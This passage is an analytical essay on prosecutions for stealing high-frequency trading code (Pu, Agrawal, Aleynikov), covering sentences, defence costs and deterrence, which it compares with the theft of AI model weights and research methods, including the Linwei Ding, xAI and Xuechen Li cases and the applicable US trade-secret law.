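The prosecutors had a reasonable answer to the claim that Pu intended no harm, since he had admitted four times in his plea agreement that he knew the thefts would injure his employers. That knowledge was enough for guilt under the EEA, but intended loss requires that the defendant's purpose was to cause the injury. The guidelines have made this explicit since November 2015, when they began defining intended loss as harm the defendant "purposely sought to inflict".

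The prosecutors also argued that Pu should be held responsible for everything he had put at risk, since the firms escaped harm only because Citadel caught him. That is a fair point about the danger of his conduct, but the amount at risk was also uncertain. Citadel's $10 million figure was almost entirely the cost of its algorithms, but Pu had taken the numbers they produced. The parties also disagreed about the value of three small test files written by his friend Uppal. The government valued them at $102,647, while the defense put them at less than $2,053, based on Uppal's estimate that they took at most 1% of his time in one year. Williams faulted Norgle for not addressing the argument about outputs and left him to determine the right figure.

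She also vacated an order that Pu pay Citadel $759,649.55 for its investigation. In a letter, Citadel listed 1,818.8 hours of work by sixteen computer analysts but did not explain how they had spent the time. An average of about 114 hours each in less than four weeks is quite possible, but the government had to prove that the hours were reasonable.

In May 2016 a judge halved Pu's prison term. Law360 reported that he had to serve six more months, although his lawyers had asked for his immediate release. He had therefore already served about a year.

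### What the other judges imposed

Judges in the same courthouse gave Agrawal and Aleynikov very different sentences less than three weeks apart. On February 28, 2011, Rakoff sentenced Agrawal to 36 months, well below the guideline range of 63 to 78 months. On March 18, Cote sentenced Aleynikov to 97 months, followed by three years of supervision, and fined him $12,500.

The probation department had recommended two years, according to Courthouse News' *Programmer Gets 8 Years for Stealing Trade Code*. Aleynikov's lawyer first asked for probation and then said in court that two years would be adequate, while prosecutors asked for eight to ten. The Associated Press (2011) reported that Cote refused leniency partly because Aleynikov had never fully admitted his guilt. She also wanted to send a stern message to people who do not consider intellectual property theft a serious crime.

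The two men's conduct doesn't explain why Aleynikov's sentence was nearly three times as long as Agrawal's. Both had taken code for use at a new firm, and both had gone to trial. Aleynikov had access to a more valuable system, but Agrawal took the code for two whole systems on at least four days and negotiated a share of the profits from copying them. Agrawal's admissions on the witness stand may have helped him. The judges' attitudes to the sentencing guidelines probably mattered too. In his sentencing opinion in *US v. Gupta*, an insider-trading case, Rakoff criticized the guidelines for focusing "largely on a single factor", the amount of money lost or gained. He gave the example of a white-collar defendant whose recommended sentence would have been about five times as long in 2003 as in 1987.

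Aleynikov served only a fraction of his 97-month sentence. Cote had revoked his bail on February 28, 2011, fearing he would flee, and the appeals court reversed his convictions 354 days later. The New York offense was a class E felony, the lowest grade, with a maximum of four years. A state judge sentenced him to time served on October 23, 2018 (Newsham, 2018, *Coder Gets Time Served In Goldman Data Theft, Will Appeal*). Agrawal, whose conviction stood, spent much longer in prison. He left in November 2012, about 31 months after his arrest. That is roughly the time served on a 36-month sentence with the usual reduction for good behavior, if he was in custody the whole time.

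### Who paid for Aleynikov's defense

Aleynikov also fought Goldman over his legal costs. The by-laws of Goldman's parent company required it to cover the legal expenses of its subsidiaries' officers, and his title had been vice president. He sued in 2012, asking the company to reimburse him for the federal case he had won and to pay for the state case as it went along. Goldman replied that it gave the title to thousands of employees who were not really officers.

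In 2013 a federal judge in New Jersey ordered Goldman to start paying the programmer's legal fees in the state case. The Third Circuit reversed that order by two votes to one in 2014 because it found the word "officer" in the company's by-law ambiguous. In 2016 a Delaware judge ruled for Goldman after a trial. He held the company responsible for the confusion because it had written the by-law and chosen the programmer's title, but found that a programmer who managed nobody was not an officer in the ordinary sense.

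### Whether the penalties deter theft

In Pu's case, Flachsbart and colleagues listed seven other trade-secret cases, with sentences ranging from four months of home confinement to 48 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that the defendants in six of the seven had received less than the sentencing guidelines recommended, and that such sentences had not sufficiently deterred would-be thieves.

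The timing of the early thefts suggests that severe penalties did not deter everyone. The FBI arrested Aleynikov in July 2009, and newspapers reported it widely. Agrawal, who worked in the same business in the same city, printed more code at the end of August. Pu began copying Citadel's data in November 2010. He still had it and was using it to trade in August 2011, five months after Judge Cote sentenced Aleynikov to 97 months in prison. Pu almost certainly knew about the case, because the man who hired Aleynikov had once run high-frequency trading at Citadel.

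At least two people took the risk of copying code while the most prominent prosecution in their field was under way. Both may have thought they would not be caught. These cases can't show how many engineers the sentences deterred, because someone who decides not to copy code leaves no record.

Long prison sentences add little deterrence if thieves don't expect to be caught. If one thief in a hundred goes to prison for 97 months, the average punishment is about one month per theft. If one in ten goes to prison for 18 months, the average is nearly two months. Engineers don't calculate this way, and most would dread any time in prison, but the comparison suggests that firms can deter more theft by checking their transfer logs than judges can by imposing longer sentences.

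Punishment also extends beyond prison. Aleynikov spent nine years fighting two prosecutions. Pu left finance and taught programming to schoolchildren, and his lawyers doubted that any trading firm would hire him again. For someone earning several hundred thousand dollars a year, the prospect of losing that career may be a stronger deterrent than an extra year in prison, provided they consider it before taking the code.

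Prosecutors charged the engineers but not Teza or Tower, the firms that hired them, although each firm stood to gain far more from the code than the engineer did. After the 2018 ruling, Jonathan Waisnor, a lawyer at Willkie, warned that employers who help recruits use stolen code might also be charged under New York law. He advised firms to watch for suspicious bulk transfers into their own systems and to have recruits promise not to use a former employer's code.

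## How closely copying model weights resembles copying trading code

The laboratories that develop the most capable AI models also keep their most valuable work in files. An AI model consists of its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and the software to run them. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, the research organization RAND called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, because they come from large investments in data, algorithms and computing power and a thief could exploit them directly.

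Trading code is small and valuable, many trusted employees can open it, and rivals want to hire those employees, so sooner or later somebody leaves with a copy. The trading cases suggest that if model weights share these features, somebody will eventually leave with them too.

Even for trading code, the argument supports only a probability of theft. Suppose each person with access has one chance in a thousand of taking the code in a given year. If 25 people have access, the size of Aleynikov's group at Goldman, the chance of at least one theft is about 2.5% in a year and 22% over ten years. If 500 people have access, the one-year chance is 39%. Nobody knows the true rate, but the chance of a theft rises with the number of people who can make a copy.

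### The size of the files

The two transfers by Aleynikov that Goldman found totaled about 17.5 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, takes up two terabytes if each one is stored in two bytes. That is about 114,000 times as much data. The table shows how long different files would take to send at 100 megabits a second, the speed of a good home connection.

| Material | Size | Time to send |
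|---|---|---|
| Plain text of 2,000 pages, at 3,000 characters a page | 6 megabytes | 0.5 seconds |
| Aleynikov's two transfers | 17.5 megabytes | 1.4 seconds |
| Weights of a small model, with 8 billion parameters | 16 gigabytes | 21 minutes |
| Weights of a model with a trillion parameters | 2 terabytes | 44 hours |

Some of the methods used to steal trading code would not work for a two-terabyte file of model weights. Agrawal carried his employer's code home on paper, but a trillion weights, printed 500 to a page, would fill two billion pages. Nobody could memorize them or describe them in handwritten notes. A thief who spread the transfer over three months, as Agrawal did with his printing, would still have to send about 22 gigabytes a day, more than a thousand times the size of Aleynikov's entire upload.

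Size is less of an obstacle inside a data center. At ten gigabits a second, two terabytes take 27 minutes to copy, and they fit on a pocket-sized drive. Laboratories also move weights between their own machines for legitimate reasons, so a large transfer isn't necessarily suspicious. A thief might also settle for a smaller model or a less precise copy. The file's size gives a laboratory a much better chance of noticing a theft than Goldman had, but only if the laboratory monitors where its large files go.

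### Who needs a copy

Aleynikov had to read Goldman's code to maintain it. Nobody reads weights this way, because a person can learn almost nothing from reading a list of a trillion numbers. An engineer can use a model by sending it questions, and a researcher who wants to retrain it can usually do so on the servers that already hold the weights. A laboratory can therefore let thousands of people use a model while allowing very few to copy its weights.

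RAND's 2024 report set out five levels of security for model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later report on protecting research methods, notes that the second level already requires a laboratory to store weights only on servers, not laptops. According to the later report, this rule alone removes whole categories of attack. Goldman had a similar rule for people working from home, but its programmers could still read the code in a window on their screens.

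The rule is harder to follow than it sounds, because a laboratory uses weights in several places. The 2024 report considered training, research, internal use, public services and copies that run on a customer's own premises. Each of these needs staff to maintain it, and some of them may be able to reach the files. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods of attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that the basic practices in their framework may already be followed by most leading developers, but they did not audit any of them.

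The strength of the trading argument therefore depends on whom each laboratory allows to download the weights. A laboratory that gives hundreds of researchers this access is in much the same position as Goldman, apart from the size of the file. The argument is much weaker if only a dozen administrators have access and none of them can act alone.

### What a recipient could do with a copy

A stolen trading program can't make money without market data, connections to exchanges, fast hardware and money to trade with. Pu lacked the right hardware and lost about $40,000. Model weights also need hardware to run. Just loading two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of ten chips with 200 gigabytes each, and serving many customers would require far more chips.

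But a buyer can rent such chips, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone with the weights can run the model, or adapt it to new tasks, without paying for any further research. Agrawal's notes were less useful than weights because Tower would have had to pay programmers for months to turn them into a working system.

Model weights, like trading code, lose commercial value quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $300 million in computing to train would cost about $106 million a year later and $37.5 million after two years. The longer a company can wait to train its own model, the less it saves by stealing one.

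A stolen model may, however, remain dangerous long after it stops being competitive, because it keeps its abilities. A dip in platinum prices disappears once enough traders know about it, but a model that can write software for breaking into computers can still do so after a better model appears. Defenders may also have better models by then, but some will be slow to use them.

A laboratory may also find it difficult to tell that anyone is using a stolen model. When Jane Street suspected that two former traders were using its strategy, it had a sudden fall in profits as evidence. A laboratory would have no such evidence if the thief ran the model in private. If the thief sold access to it, the laboratory could put the same questions to both models and compare the answers, but further training might disguise the copy.

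Similar answers could also result from distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without access to the weights. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Trading firms hardly face this problem because outsiders cannot query their systems. Distillation gives a laboratory's rivals part of what the weights offer, so they have less reason to steal them.

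### Rivals, states and the public

Teza had no trading software when it hired Aleynikov. A leading AI laboratory already has its own model, and it would find a competitor's weights awkward to use because it would have to hide the origin of an enormous file from its own engineers, any of whom might report it. Stolen weights would be more useful to a company that is far behind, or to a government.

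RAND's two reports sort attackers into five classes. The lowest is an amateur who spends up to $1,000 over several days. The highest is an operation with the equivalent of a thousand experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and the resources of a state. Aleynikov and Agrawal would fit in the third class, which includes disgruntled employees, criminal syndicates and industrial spies. No foreign government is known to have directed any of the thefts of trading code. The cases show what an employee may do for a better job, but not what someone may do if an intelligence service bribes or blackmails them, or gets them hired as its agent.

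The victims differ as well. When an engineer steals trading code, the firm loses money and a competitor may gain it. Stolen weights could also harm people outside the laboratory, for instance if a criminal removes the model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital's computers. A loss figure like the one judges used to sentence Pu measures harm to the owners, so it would leave out the harm to the hospital.

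This difference affects how much a delay is worth. By keeping a signal secret for a year, a trading firm may earn most of what it will ever make from it. Sytsma (2026) concludes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. He thinks the long-run task is to control whatever allows models to be used for harm, more than the models themselves. On that view, protecting weights is still worthwhile if people use the extra time to prepare.

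### Research methods are the closer match

Trading code is more like a laboratory's training code and research methods than like its model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. An insight may be a trick that takes a few sentences to explain, or a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, which is still shorter than what Aleynikov uploaded.

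Engineers have to read this material to do their jobs. It is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a laboratory cannot confine it to a few servers. Experts at a RAND workshop said that some of the most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They worried most about human sources, including employees who talk carelessly without meaning harm. These are the judgments of twenty people, not a count of thefts, but they fit the trading cases, in which firms could block a port and still not control what an engineer remembered.

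A method is useful for longer than a single set of weights, because a laboratory can apply it to every model it trains afterwards. But the recipient needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. Agrawal's notes also required a recipient with the resources to use them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, as the main defense, dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Société Générale tried this by keeping Agrawal away from ADP, but one copying mistake undid it. AI tools may make such mistakes more common. The RAND researchers warn that an internal coding assistant with access to everything could reveal one group's work to another, and Cubist accuses Xin Jin of using AI assistants to collect a colleague's research.

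Separating research groups also slows research, since a good idea often combines the work of several groups. At the strictest level in the RAND framework, staff could not work on protected methods from home and would face limits on travel. The experts disagreed about whether such measures are worthwhile. A trading firm would face the same choice, but it would be protecting only its own profits.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

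The best-documented prosecution of an AI engineer is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centers where the company trains and runs its AI models. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The case did not concern model weights or training methods.

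The files described Google's own AI chips, the systems that connect thousands of chips, a custom network card, and the software that assigns work to this equipment. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* put the total at more than 2,000 pages. The material related to an AI model roughly as Goldman's platform related to its trading algorithms. It contained no model, but a company could not train a large one without something similar.

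Like Aleynikov, Ding was allowed to see the information he copied as part of his job. He copied text into a note-taking program and uploaded the documents, much as Agrawal had pasted code into word-processing files. Within a month of the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up emailed him about a job as its chief technology officer. Ding later founded his own company, Zhisuan, and circulated a document about Google's platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Goldman's witnesses had made a similar point when they compared its code to the answers in the back of a book.

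Google restricted the files to employees whose work required them and logged transfers from its network, but it still took about nineteen months to find the uploads. In early December 2023, it noticed that Ding had uploaded more files, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his earlier activity only at the end of the month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It had relied for a time on an engineer's word, as Tradeworx had, although its records, like Goldman's, showed what had happened once somebody checked them.

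Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August and upheld the others, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervision and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing.

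Ding's sentence was about a third of Agrawal's. His case shows that an engineer can remove valuable AI documents from a company with good logs, but not that he could have removed a model, because 2,000 pages of text take up even less space than the files Goldman missed.

### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

A dispute between two American laboratories is closer to the Tower and Teza cases. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, accusing him of stealing secrets about its AI model, Grok, to take to its rival OpenAI. Li had resigned three days after selling about $7 million of xAI shares. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, Li admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, and also admitted trying to conceal it.

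Li also faces a criminal investigation by the FBI. If he refuses to answer questions in the civil case, xAI can ask the court to draw conclusions from his silence, but prosecutors may use any answers he gives, according to Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*.

xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI over confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 because the complaint identified no misconduct by OpenAI, only "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time". That is good evidence that laboratories want one another's staff, but not that they want stolen files. xAI tried again, and Lin dismissed the suit for good on June 15. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew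 he might have, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Her ruling does not decide the case against Li himself.

Lin also held that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. Otherwise, almost any job interview would be grounds for a lawsuit. Tower went much further with Agrawal by discussing how to replicate his employer's systems and offering him a share of the profits from the copies. Lin's ruling also shows that research methods are hard to protect, because an engineer can explain one in an ordinary conversation and his old employer may never find out.

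### Weights as trade secrets

Model weights fit the federal definition of a trade secret as well as trading code does, provided the developer protects them. Published weights are no longer secret, though the developer's training data and methods may still qualify.

Several defenses that engineers have raised in trading-code cases would fail for model weights. No engineer could claim that a trillion particular numbers were part of his general skill. He also could not plausibly claim to have arrived at them independently, because training involves chance, and two runs with the same method normally produce different numbers. In Ho's case, experts argued over whether similar code proved copying, but if investigators found a laboratory's exact weights on a former employee's drive, the main dispute would be over how they got there.

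Selling access to a model keeps its weights secret, because customers receive only its answers. A rival that learns from those answers could claim to be doing lawful reverse engineering. The developer might reply that the rival agreed to terms of use forbidding this, but the dispute would be about what the rival could learn from the answers, not about a copied file.

Section 1832 also requires a link between the secret and commerce, and in 2012 Congress broadened what counts as a link. The table shows how the old and new wording would apply to weights under the reasoning of the federal appeals court in New York, though no court has decided these cases.

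| What the laboratory does with the model | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access to it as a service | Probably covered, unless a court found that a service is not a product | Covered |
| Tests it before a planned launch | Probably covered, with the same doubt | Covered |
| Uses it in-house to write software for sale | Probably covered | Covered |
| Uses it in-house for research alone | Probably not covered | Uncertain |

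A model that writes software for sale would have met the old test more easily than Goldman's trading system, which Jacobs excluded partly because it made nothing that entered commerce. The court might also have accepted the software as the product, since Raggi required only some connection between the secret and the product.

A model used only by its developer's own researchers is the hardest case. It may play no part in any sale, so it is less clearly "used in" commerce than Goldman's trading system was. Prosecutors would probably argue that its weights are related to the products the research will lead to. That argument is reasonable if the laboratory is developing such products, but weaker if it keeps the model only to study how models behave.

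### An upload or a missing drive

As with trading code, the National Stolen Property Act (NSPA) would probably cover an engineer who carried the laboratory's own drive across a state line, but not one who uploaded the weights to his own server. Two terabytes of weights are quicker to carry than to send over an ordinary connection, so this distinction might come up more often with weights than with trading code. Prosecutors can avoid the distinction by charging trade-secret theft under section 1832, which covers both methods. In Ding's case they charged only trade-secret theft and economic espionage.

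New York's law on secret scientific material would also cover both methods if the engineer made the copy there and weights count as such material. The law protects articles that record a scientific or technical process. Source code sets out a process that a programmer can follow, but nobody can read a process in a list of weights. A prosecutor could answer that a computer uses the weights to carry out a process, which seems to satisfy the law's purpose, though not obviously its wording.

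Strict limits on access would also help prosecutors use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They could not use it against Aleynikov because Goldman had let him open the code. If a laboratory lets an engineer query a model but blocks him from its weight files, getting around the block means entering a closed part of the system, which is the kind of conduct the Supreme Court said the act covers.

### When a foreign state may benefit

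An engineer who secretly sends weights to a foreign intelligence service could be charged under section 1831, which carries the longer maximum sentence. Prosecutors must prove that he intended or knew that his offense would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Before Ding's trial, Chhabria ruled that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported, so the engineer could be guilty even if nobody had asked him for the weights.

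Taking trade secrets to a private company abroad is not necessarily economic espionage. Prosecutors showed that Ding had cited Chinese policy in presentations to investors and had applied to a Shanghai talent program, writing that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. A company memo said that Zhisuan planned to sell its services to government agencies. Chhabria found that this evidence did not prove economic espionage. He wrote that none of Ding's colleagues appeared to have ties to the government and that the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding intended "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

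The ruling rests on a fine distinction, because a company that sells useful services to a government presumably expects the government to benefit from them. But a founder who wants investors and subsidies will naturally praise national policy, whatever his own motives. The timing also helped Ding, since the intention Chhabria described came months after the main uploads ended.

For model weights, the legal distinction between stealing for a company and stealing for a government may have little to do with the danger. A private start-up could pass a stolen model to its government in an afternoon, and the engineer who supplied it might not intend this or know about it. He would then face a lower maximum sentence than if he had dealt with the government himself, although the result would be the same. Moolenaar's bill would remove this difference for companies based in designated countries.

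The US government has already acted against the companies around Ding without having to prove such a link. On October 19, 2026, it sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three related entities under a law on the theft of American intellectual property (VOA Chinese, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Teza and Tower never faced such a penalty, but the sanctions will do little to stop a company that can raise all its money in China.
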